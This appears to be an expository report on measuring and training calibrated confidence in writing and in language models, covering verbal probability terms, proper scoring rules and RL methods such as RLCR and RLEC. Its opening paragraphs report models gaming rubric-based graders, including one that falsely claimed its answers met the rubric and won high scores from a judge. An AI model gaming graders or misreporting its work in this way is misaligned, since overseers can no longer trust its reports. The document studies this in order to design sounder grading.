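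Models can also exploit graders by sounding too sure. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that during training against a written rubric, a model increasingly stated that its responses met the rubric, even when they lacked the required explanation. The judge sometimes gave these responses high scores. The researchers regraded them with a prompt that gave no credit for such claims and required the judge to quote the text that met each criterion. An essay rubric could similarly give credit for caution only when the writer hedges a particular claim and gives a reason for doubting it.

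Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse responses if the rubric leaves out qualities that matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models whose responses met more of the listed criteria but became less factually precise and less concise. A rubric that gives a point for "acknowledges uncertainty" could have the same effect, because a stock sentence at the end of an essay would earn the point without identifying which claims are uncertain.

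The placement of hedges strongly affects what readers accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted an AI partner's wrong turns 59% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to only the wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell to 34%, while people accepted correct turns about as often as before.

The results were worse when the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, which picked out real errors 69% of the time. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the errors it flagged, but from 87% to 49% for the correct turns it flagged by mistake. These changes were not statistically significant overall, since the experiment had few turns of each kind. They suggest that training a model to hedge more often could lead readers to reject as much additional good advice as bad, unless the model also learns which of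 its claims are weak.

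## What "likely" means: verbal probabilities and the measurement of calibration

A system can learn to hedge its weak claims only if a grader can judge whether a hedge fits the evidence. To judge this, the grader has to know how probable a "likely" claim should be.

Suppose an analyst publishes ten forecasts about new bus lanes, marks each one "likely", and seven come true. If "likely" means 60%, she was underconfident by 10 percentage points, but if it means 80%, she was overconfident by 10. A grader using the first meaning would tell her to express more confidence, and one using the second would tell her to hedge more.

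Ten forecasts are also too few to judge her by. A writer whose "likely" claims come true 60% of the time would get seven or more out of ten right about 38% of the time, and one whose claims come true 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right about 32% of the time. With a thousand forecasts, 700 of them true, chance would hardly matter, but the two meanings of "likely" would still be 20 percentage points apart.

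The grader could let "likely" cover everything from 60% to 80%. This is closer to how people use the word, but it is easier to satisfy, because writers whose "likely" claims come true 61% and 79% of the time would both pass.

### How much readers disagree

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent, a member of the board that produced the estimate, put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed on the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

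Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They first tried 11 phrases, then decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and cut the list to five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. Kent accepted "likely" as a synonym for "probable". The bands leave gaps, so an analyst who thought an event had a 15% chance would have no word for it.

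Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose her words. Kent admitted there was truth in the second point. Wark's survey from the period, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

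A word can also be vague for a single reader. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) describes each term with a membership function, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it definitely fits). For one reader, "likely" might not fit a 40% chance at all (0), partly fit a 60% chance (0.5) and definitely fit a 75% chance (1).

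The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed vocabulary much like Kent's. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a study in which 223 people read 13 sentences from or based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability the authors intended. Some readers saw only the words, though about half of these could look up the official meanings. Others saw a numerical range beside each term.

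| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Interpretations varied widely around the medians. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the sentences contained no numbers, 64% of participants put at least some of the terms in the wrong order, compared with 50% when they saw numerical ranges.

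The typical reader who saw only the words interpreted both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as 33%. Awkward phrasing may have contributed, because three of the six sentences with these terms contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue". But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The gap between readers' interpretations and the official meaning varies by country, and *Lost in translation?* found it much greater among Chinese readers than British ones. FERN's news summary of the larger survey, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, reports that 27% of people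 interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did so when they saw the numbers.

### Ways to turn a word into a number

A fixed dictionary such as Kent's or the IPCC's works best when writer and reader both know it. A grader who applies one to a student's essay judges her by definitions she has never seen.

A survey of readers can supply more natural definitions. Budescu describes a study that derived new ranges for four IPCC terms from the everyday usage of American respondents, then tested them on Australian and British respondents. The new ranges matched about 40% of readings, compared with 26% for the official ranges. Most readings still fell outside the new ranges, which shows that better definitions have limited effect when readers disagree with one another.

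Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies of human readers into a table of 115 markers, each with an average value based on about 336 ratings. If a text contains several markers, the researchers average their values. That can work for a short answer, but if an essay says "certainly" about one claim and "perhaps" about another, averaging wrongly treats both claims as moderately confident.

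The choice of dictionary or survey can reverse the verdict on the analyst whose "likely" forecasts came true 70% of the time.

| Source of the meaning | "Likely" means | Verdict on the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's table | 63% to 87%, centred on 75% | Within the range, but 5 points overconfident against its centre |
| IPCC's official scale | Over 66% | Matches |
| Median reader in Budescu and colleagues' study, words only | 67% | 3 points underconfident |
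| Survey average from Duan and colleagues | 65.5% | 4.5 points underconfident |

A single average also conceals how many readers will misunderstand her. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent the wording of a statement as a distribution over the probabilities that different readers would attach to it. They use a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β:

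average reading = α / (α + β)

agreement between readers = α + β

Readers may take two phrases to mean 70% on average but agree more closely about one than the other. If α is 14 and β is 6, the standard deviation is 10 points, so about two thirds of readers fall between 60% and 80%. If α is 1.4 and β is 0.6, the standard deviation is 26 points, and the phrase conveys very little. A writer can be calibrated on average with either phrase, but the second will mislead many more people. The spreads in Yeh and colleagues' list of hedges measure differences among language models' readings, and people may disagree more or less.

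### Language models as readers

A language model can judge how sure a whole sentence sounds, including wording that no dictionary lists. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to score how decisively a text stated its claims. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67 for short hedged answers and 0.68 for 800 texts of various lengths. The instructions matter a great deal, since scores from an earlier study's set-up correlated at only 0.21 on the short answers.

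A model's own beliefs can distort how it interprets another speaker's expressions of uncertainty. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models to estimate how sure another speaker was of a statement. Seven of ten models translated uncertainty expressions into numbers much as people do. But whether the statement was true affected the models' estimates much more than people's. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, report that models gave the same expression a higher probability if they believed the statement.

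This bias could make an analyst look like a better forecaster than she is. Suppose a model has information about how the bus lanes turned out, and rates "likely" at 75% in the seven true forecasts and 55% in the three false ones. The average is 69%, close to the 70% of forecasts that were true, so she seems almost perfectly calibrated. She also seems able to tell her true forecasts from her false ones, although she used the same word for all ten. A grader can avoid this by replacing each claim with a neutral one before asking how sure the analyst sounds.

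Petridis and colleagues tested the words on their own. They gave 19 models 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the ratings with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did. They rated most words somewhat higher, with the largest difference for "possible", at about 51% against 37%. People disagree about this word, and Ulmer and colleagues report that its meaning ranges from 17% to 89%. Some people use it for anything that can't be ruled out and others for a small chance. Kent wanted to reserve it for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

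The researchers then gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that described it, and later asked the model to turn its own word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7, worse than the average error of about 25 it would have had by answering 50 every time. A small model may therefore be a poor choice for scoring hedges even if its definitions look sensible. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not bring them closer to people's.

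### Whether a model's own markers track its accuracy

A model can correctly estimate that people take "likely" to mean about 65% and still use the word in answers that are right 90% of the time. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) examined how seven models used confidence phrases, or markers, in their own answers to seven sets of questions. It defined a marker's confidence as the share of correct answers among those that contained it. If a model is right on 80 of 100 answers marked "fairly certain", that phrase has a confidence of 80% for that model on those questions.

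The researchers then checked whether the words' values held for new questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 points when the new questions came from the same set and 17.7 when they came from a different one. Asking the models for numerical confidence gave an error of 16.6. The words look better than numbers on the same set partly because the researchers had learned the words' values from similar questions but took the numbers as stated.

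Even the ranking of a model's markers by accuracy changed from one question set to another, with an average correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. Answers with a given marker tended to be correct more often on sets where the model did well overall, so the same phrase could accompany reliable answers to easy questions and poor answers to hard ones. More accurate models were more consistent, but this comparison covers only seven models, all from the GPT-4o generation or earlier.

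Liu, Zong and colleagues also criticise the models because few markers had an accuracy under 10%. That standard seems too strict, because most of the sets use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, on which a guess is usually right at least a fifth of the time.

Duan and colleagues tried to learn a separate dictionary for each model. Their program uses 300 training questions from each set to find the marker values that best predict which answers are right. Because some phrases are rare, it also pulls phrases with similar spelling towards similar values. On science questions, it gave GPT-4o's "very likely" a value of 0.355, compared with 0.853 for human readers, and its "likely" a value of 0.

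These figures probably exaggerate the difference. It is hard to believe GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely". The program also gave "can" and "reasonable to assume" the same value as "very likely", 0.355, which suggests it had too few examples to distinguish them.

Still, the learned values separated right answers from wrong ones better. On school mathematics problems, the human table gave GPT-4o's right answers a higher confidence than its wrong ones only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. The learned table did so about 60% of the time.

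A learned dictionary can't show whether a writer is calibrated, however, because it defines her words from her own forecasting record. It would set the analyst's "likely" at 70%, and her measured error would be zero. Someone who reads her forecasts every week could use that number, but a new reader who takes "likely" to mean 85% would still be misled.

*MetaFaith* compares a model's wording with how consistently it makes a claim. The method splits a response into separate claims and scores the decisiveness of each from 0 to 1. It then has the model answer the same question 20 more times and measures the share of answers that support each claim:

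faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and consistency

If a model states a claim with a decisiveness of 0.9 but only 12 of the 20 other answers support it, the gap is 0.3 and the claim scores 0.7.

Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found that the models' wording poorly reflected how consistent their answers were. A simple instruction to express uncertainty helped only a little. They propose instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its own confidence and include it in the answer. These raised faithfulness, the match between wording and consistency, by up to 61%, and people preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

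A faithful model can still be inaccurate, since it can be consistently wrong. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy sometimes made faithfulness worse. The measure also suits questions better than persuasive essays. A model told to argue for a bus lane will probably claim in all 20 versions that the lane works, because of its instructions rather than the evidence.

### Context, negation and scope

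Even a good dictionary gives each probability word one number, but people interpret the same word differently depending on what it describes. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. Severity also matters. In a 2006 study by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, people thought "possible" deafness was more probable than "possible" insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Readers may assume, with some reason, that a speaker is softening bad news, because people do hedge more when the consequences are serious.

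Negative wording can also distort estimates of confidence. In the older studies that Petridis and colleagues used, people's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. A grader who subtracts the value of "unlikely" from 100 will therefore read "it is unlikely that the lane failed" as expressing 15 points more confidence in the lane than "it is likely that the lane worked". For the 19 models, this gap was only about 4 points.

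A grader should not convert hedges that limit scope, such as the "most" in "the lane shortened most commutes", into probabilities. The human table from Duan and colleagues gives "can" a value of 0.57. That value would make a careful writer look 43 points underconfident for saying "gambling can be addictive", which is plainly true. A grader has to remove scope hedges, and hedges that express only politeness, before using a dictionary.

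The claim also has to be clear enough to check. Budescu and colleagues point to an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, where readers may disagree about both the probability and what counts as large. If the analyst had written that a lane would "likely improve traffic", two graders who both took "likely" to mean 70% could still disagree about whether traffic had improved, so one might count seven true forecasts where the other counted six. Once the graders agree on the number and the outcome, they can apply a proper scoring rule.

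## Scoring confidence with proper scoring rules

Suppose a grader and an analyst agree that "likely" means 70%, and that a bus lane succeeds if trips become at least three minutes faster. The grader still needs a rule for turning the 70% and the result into a score. One natural rule gives the analyst the probability she assigned to the actual outcome, so she gets 0.7 points if the lane succeeds and 0.3 if it fails. This rule rewards her for overstating her confidence. If she believes the chance is 70%, she can expect 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%.

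### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. To state the two best-known rules, let q be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false.

Brier loss = (q − y)²

Logarithmic loss = −ln(q) if the claim is true, −ln(1 − q) if it is false

Both are losses, so lower is better. The table shows the loss an analyst can expect from reporting different probabilities if she really thinks the chance is 70%.

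| Report | Brier loss if true | Brier loss if false | Expected Brier loss | Log loss if true | Log loss if false | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, writers get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score penalizes overstating by 20 points as much as understating by 20 points. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and giving 100% to one false claim makes the loss infinite, so the average is hard to use when people or models sometimes report certainty. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) keeps every probability at least one millionth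 away from 0 and 1, which caps the loss at about 13.8.

### Why the honest report scores best

The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. If the analyst believes the claim has probability p and states q, her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If someone believes a claim has probability p of being true but states q, her expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so any report other than p raises her expected loss by (q − p)². A scoring rule is strictly proper when the honest report is the only best one, as it is here. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because the slope of its expected loss is zero only where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which gives q = p.

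The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score. A forecaster competing for a single prize may do better by exaggerating, because an extreme forecast that turns out right will beat more cautious ones.

### Calibrated claims and informative claims

Ana and Ben, two of the three writers who assessed the same 100 claims, were both perfectly calibrated, although only Ben separated strong claims from weak ones. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average Brier loss into parts that tell them apart. Group the claims by stated probability. Then

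average Brier loss = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that were true. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for these claims.

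| Writer | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Cleo | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

Ben's whole advantage over Ana comes from resolution. The share of true claims was 30 percentage points above average in his 90% group and 30 points below average in his 30% group.

Calibration error alone would not show this difference, so *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) also plots how widely its language models' confidence varied.

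The uncertainty term depends on the claims, not the writer's skill. A writer who makes only obvious claims will have a low Brier loss, so comparing two writers' average losses is fair only if they assess the same claims.

### What a taste for confidence does to the score

Now suppose the grader likes assertive writing and adds a bonus of b times the stated probability to the negative Brier loss. The analyst's expected score becomes

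bq − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Its slope is b − 2(q − p), which is zero when

q = p + b/2

The best report is therefore her belief plus half the bonus rate b, capped at 100%. If she thinks the lane has a 60% chance of success and b is 0.4, her best report is 80%. Honestly reporting 60% would earn her 0.04 points less on average.

With a b of 0.4, this inflates every claim below the cap by 20 points, so a reader who knows b can subtract 20 points and recover what she believes. But she should state everything she believes at 80% or above as certain, so a reader cannot distinguish her fairly strong claims from her strongest. In an essay, she would write "the lane works" whether the evidence for it was good or overwhelming.

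A grader can reduce the distortion by giving accuracy more weight, but can eliminate it only by removing the bonus. If the Brier loss counts ten times as much and the bonus stays the same, the analyst should say 62%. The distortion is a little smaller with the logarithmic score, because the same bonus moves her best report from 60% to about 69%, and no bonus, however large, would make it 100% unless she was already certain.

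A penalty for confidence has the opposite effect. With a b of −0.4, she should say 40%. In practice, the bonus can arise without anyone choosing it, when raters prefer assertive text.

### Scoring an argument claim by claim

To apply these rules to an essay, a grader has to split it into claims, assign each a probability, find out which are true, score them and combine the scores. Compound sentences need splitting because one like "trips got faster and side streets stayed quiet" can be half right. The grader should write down the test for each claim before looking at the evidence, so that the evidence doesn't influence the test.

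Suppose the analyst's essay on the bus lane contains four claims that the grader can check.

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier loss | Loss if stated as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips on the road became at least three minutes faster | 95% | True | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Trips on a similar road without a lane did not | 80% | True | 0.04 | 0 |
| More people took the bus | 70% | True | 0.09 | 0 |
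| Traffic on the side streets did not rise | 60% | False | 0.36 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.123 | 0.25 |

A columnist who stated all four claims as certain would have been right about three and still scored no better than someone who answered 50% to everything. The analyst was also wrong about the side streets, but she had warned her readers that she might be.

If traffic on the side streets had not risen, her average loss would have been 0.073 instead of 0.123. Because a single outcome can change the average this much, the grader should pool claims from many essays.

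Band and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure on machine-written biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia. They had a language model split each biography into claims, discard the subjective ones and check the rest against Wikipedia. The model took numerical probabilities directly from the text and converted phrases using a short list from a study of human readers. The researchers then measured calibration error rather than Brier loss over all the claims together.

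### Claims that are hard to score

The table leaves out the essay's main claim, that the lane caused the faster trips, because nobody can rerun the year without the lane. The grader could ask a panel of transport researchers how likely the claim is and, if they say 80%, use 0.8 in place of y. Under the Brier score, the analyst then does best by reporting the probability she expects the panel to give. This works well if the panel knows more than she does, but badly if the panel shares a popular mistake, because she would lose points for disagreeing. If the grader leaves the claim out, the analyst can exaggerate it without losing points.

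Claims can also depend on one another. If the device that timed the trips was faulty, the claims about both roads may be wrong. Honest probabilities still minimize the expected total loss, because it is the sum of the expected losses whether or not the claims are related. But related claims provide fewer independent tests. Four independent claims at 80% will usually give an average loss near 0.16, while four that are either all true or all false will give 0.04 or 0.64. A grader should merge restatements of the same fact, or a writer who repeats a safe claim five times will get credit for it five times.

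Dependence also makes it unsafe to calculate a conclusion's probability from those of its premises. If a conclusion needs three premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 73% if they are independent, but can be anywhere from 70% to 90% if they are not. Asking the writer for a separate probability for the conclusion is simpler.

A writer can improve her average by leaving out risky claims. Without the claim about side streets, the analyst's average loss would fall from 0.123 to 0.044, but readers would lose the most useful caveat in the essay. If the grader instead gave each claim 0.25 minus its Brier loss and added up the results, a claim honestly stated at probability p would earn (p − 0.5)² on average. This is never negative, so the writer would have no reason to drop the claim. However, an obvious claim at 99% would earn 0.24 and a disputed one at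 70% only 0.04, so writers would fill their essays with obvious claims. The grader can prevent this by choosing the questions in advance and treating any that an essay doesn't address as if the writer had answered 50%.

Training a model to be accurate can push it to say too little or too much. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward for factual accuracy that needs extra terms for detail and relevance, because otherwise a model can score well with very short answers. A reward that adds a point for every true claim instead encourages the model to make as many claims as possible. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore subtracts a fixed penalty for each claim. If the penalty is 0.3, a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 30% chance of being true. The method also excludes the words and numbers that express confidence from this stage of training, so that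 the pressure to make true claims doesn't undo the calibration the model learned earlier.

An inference such as "trips got faster, so the lane worked" is harder to score because the step from premise to conclusion can be weak even when both are true. A grader can check a deductive step by logic. For other steps, she can ask for a conditional probability, such as the chance that a lane works given that trips got faster, and compare it with how often lanes worked on many similar roads where trips got faster. This tests the general pattern, but not whether it applies to this road.

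Value judgments have no outcome to score against. "The city should build a second lane" depends partly on how much a commuter's time matters compared with a shopkeeper's parking spaces. The grader could instead score a prediction, such as whether most residents will support a second lane, but that is a different claim. Band and colleagues dropped subjective claims, which is reasonable for a biography. In a persuasive essay, doing so would often remove the conclusion, so a proper scoring rule can be used to grade the factual support but not the whole argument.

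### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Band and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by scoring readers' forecasts instead of the text. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its writing can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. If a paragraph leaves out the answer to such a question, readers make worse forecasts and the score drops.

In "Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations", Band et al. trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from the model and had another model summarise them, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. They trained Llama to write such summaries directly. Then they used reinforcement learning. A separate model read each paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question, and the reward was the logarithmic score,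 which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. They added a penalty if the probabilities didn't add up to 100%, since otherwise a paragraph could gain by making every answer seem likely.

The resulting model had much lower calibration error than versions trained only to be factual, and was at least as accurate, with both human and simulated readers. GPT-4 was far more accurate than this small model, but their calibration errors were comparable. The calibrated models were less precise in the biographies, where a higher proportion of their claims were vague but true, and so still counted towards accuracy. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, for example, the only claim stated with certainty is that he had a profound influence on Formula 1.

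Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also trained models with a listener in mind, but without a proper scoring rule. A simulated listener saw a model's response with the answer blanked out and decided from the wording alone whether to accept it. The researchers ranked the four possible results:

1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that the listener rejects
2. a right answer that the listener rejects
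3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts

Training the models to prefer responses with better results teaches them when to sound sure and when to sound unsure, but it gives them no reason to distinguish 70% confidence from 90% if the listener would accept both.

Training still helped people reject wrong answers. Five annotators judged answers to trivia questions whose correct answers they didn't know. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral 7B and 17 from the trained version, a 47% drop, and about as many right answers from each (31 and 30). The study was small, with fewer than 80 usable answers per version. In a larger automated test, the trained model gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from 1% before training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55 and its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to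 0.90. Some of its confident answers were rude, such as one that justified a date with "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually rewards a model only for being right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward gives a model no reason to lower its confidence in a wrong answer. In 2025, Damani and colleagues added a proper score for stated confidence, a method called RLCR, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) summarises. With the Brier score, the reward is

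reward = y − (q − y)²

Both parts are necessary because, with the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both parts, an answer that has probability p of being correct earns p² on average if the model states its confidence as p, so the best strategy is to give the most probable answer and state its true probability. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *LoVeC* (2025) extends the idea to long texts, using a logarithmic rule to reward the confidence score for each statement and adding rewards for informativeness and format.

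Yeh and colleagues edit a model's answers without changing the model. Their program estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects the estimate using past right and wrong answers, and looks up hedges that readers would take to express the corrected confidence. Another model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction.

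### Stating the threshold in the question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Penalties for wrong answers, like the λ described earlier, are an old remedy, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in each question, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in special tests for hallucination. The instruction would say to answer only if more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for an answer with probability p is

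p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 90% gives 9. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will score higher on some tests and a bold one on others. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by answering more freely when the penalty is lower.

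This grading is closely related to the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each score by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. It shows that if a model answers whenever its stated confidence reaches the threshold, adding up these scores over all thresholds and doubling the total gives the RLCR reward. Grading at a single threshold checks only whether the model's confidence is on the correct side of that threshold, while the Brier score checks this at every threshold.

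Wu and colleagues had earlier tried to train one model to follow different thresholds, but it behaved the same whatever the threshold. He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine step in training. The program generates several responses to a question, compares their rewards and divides the differences by their spread. If half the responses are wrong and half are "I don't know", this division gives the same result whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. He and colleagues removed the division and, to keep the largest penalties from destabilising training, shrank the rewards for high thresholds as training went on.

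The experiments compared the paper's method, RLEC, with RLCR and with ordinary training for right answers, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model trained on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The table pools all the questions from eight test sets. The shortfall is how far the answers' accuracy fell below the threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0% to 90%.

| Model and training | Accuracy when it answers everything | Average shortfall | Average score |
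|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30B, ordinary | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

Both methods improved the score with little or no loss of accuracy. The 9.0 for the smaller RLCR model is probably an artefact. A model that never states 90% confidence answers nothing at the 90% threshold, and counting that as 0% accuracy adds exactly 9 points to the average. The model also scored 9.0 on school mathematics questions, 93% of which it got right.

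The improvement was uneven. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller RLEC model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, even the larger model fell short of the threshold by 37 points on average.

Thresholds suit short questions better than arguments. Kalai and colleagues treat a longer text as wrong if it contains a single falsehood, and acknowledge that counting the errors would be more natural. An essay with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of containing no errors, so a model that needed to be 50% sure of the whole essay would not write it. Applying the threshold to each claim avoids this, but a model with a 75% threshold would then leave out a claim about the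 lane's effect that it was 70% sure of. Kalai and colleagues also note that models can express doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions, and that giving a numerical probability for everything would sound unnatural.

### Whether calibration carries over to new subjects

Training a model to hedge its trivia answers will help with arguments only if the skill carries over. Band and colleagues found that it carried over from trivia to science and biomedical questions and to biographies. Results from 2026 are more mixed and depend on how much the new questions differ from the training questions.

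Calibration methods often work on new tasks that resemble the old ones. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on one set of open-ended factual questions and tested them on another, and its method had the lowest or nearly the lowest calibration error on the models it highlights. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on mathematics, and the improvement carried over to graduate-level science and trivia questions. It treats SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme change. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that a program's training on one task transferred best to tasks that required similar thinking. Training the program on seven varied sets of questions reduced its calibration error on GAIA, a test of AI agents not included in that training, to 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best version trained directly on GAIA.

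*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate model to estimate confidence, and this estimator stayed well calibrated when moved from mathematics to factual questions. It also worked on earlier and later versions of the same answering model, but less consistently on versions that had gone through a lot of RLCR training. By contrast, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that signals of confidence inside a model transferred between similar sets of questions but showed no stable benefit across factual recall, logic and mathematics.

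Afrin and Shihab had language models judge answers in eight areas, including mathematics, summaries and computer code, by giving the probability that each answer was correct. The eight main judges, all small models, had an average Brier loss of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.232.

The researchers then fitted a correction in one area and applied it in another, for 448 combinations of a judge and a pair of areas. Platt scaling, a common two-parameter correction, made the judge's Brier loss worse than no correction in 34% of cases. A one-parameter correction fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new area did so in only 9%. Each area had only 40 answers, so the results for any one combination are noisy.

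Knowing how often answers are right in the new area is not enough to choose a correction. Afrin and Shihab give the example of a judge that rates half the answers as 25% likely to be right and the other half as 75% likely. In one area, those ratings are accurate. In another, the answers rated at 25% are right 75% of the time, and those rated at 75% are right 25% of the time. Each area has half its answers right, but a correction that fits the first is badly wrong in the second.

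A grader of bus lane essays should check a judge's probabilities against resolved claims from such essays, not rely on the judge's record with trivia. Sixteen claims may be enough for a rough correction, but they should come from different essays, because claims in the same essay tend to be right or wrong together.
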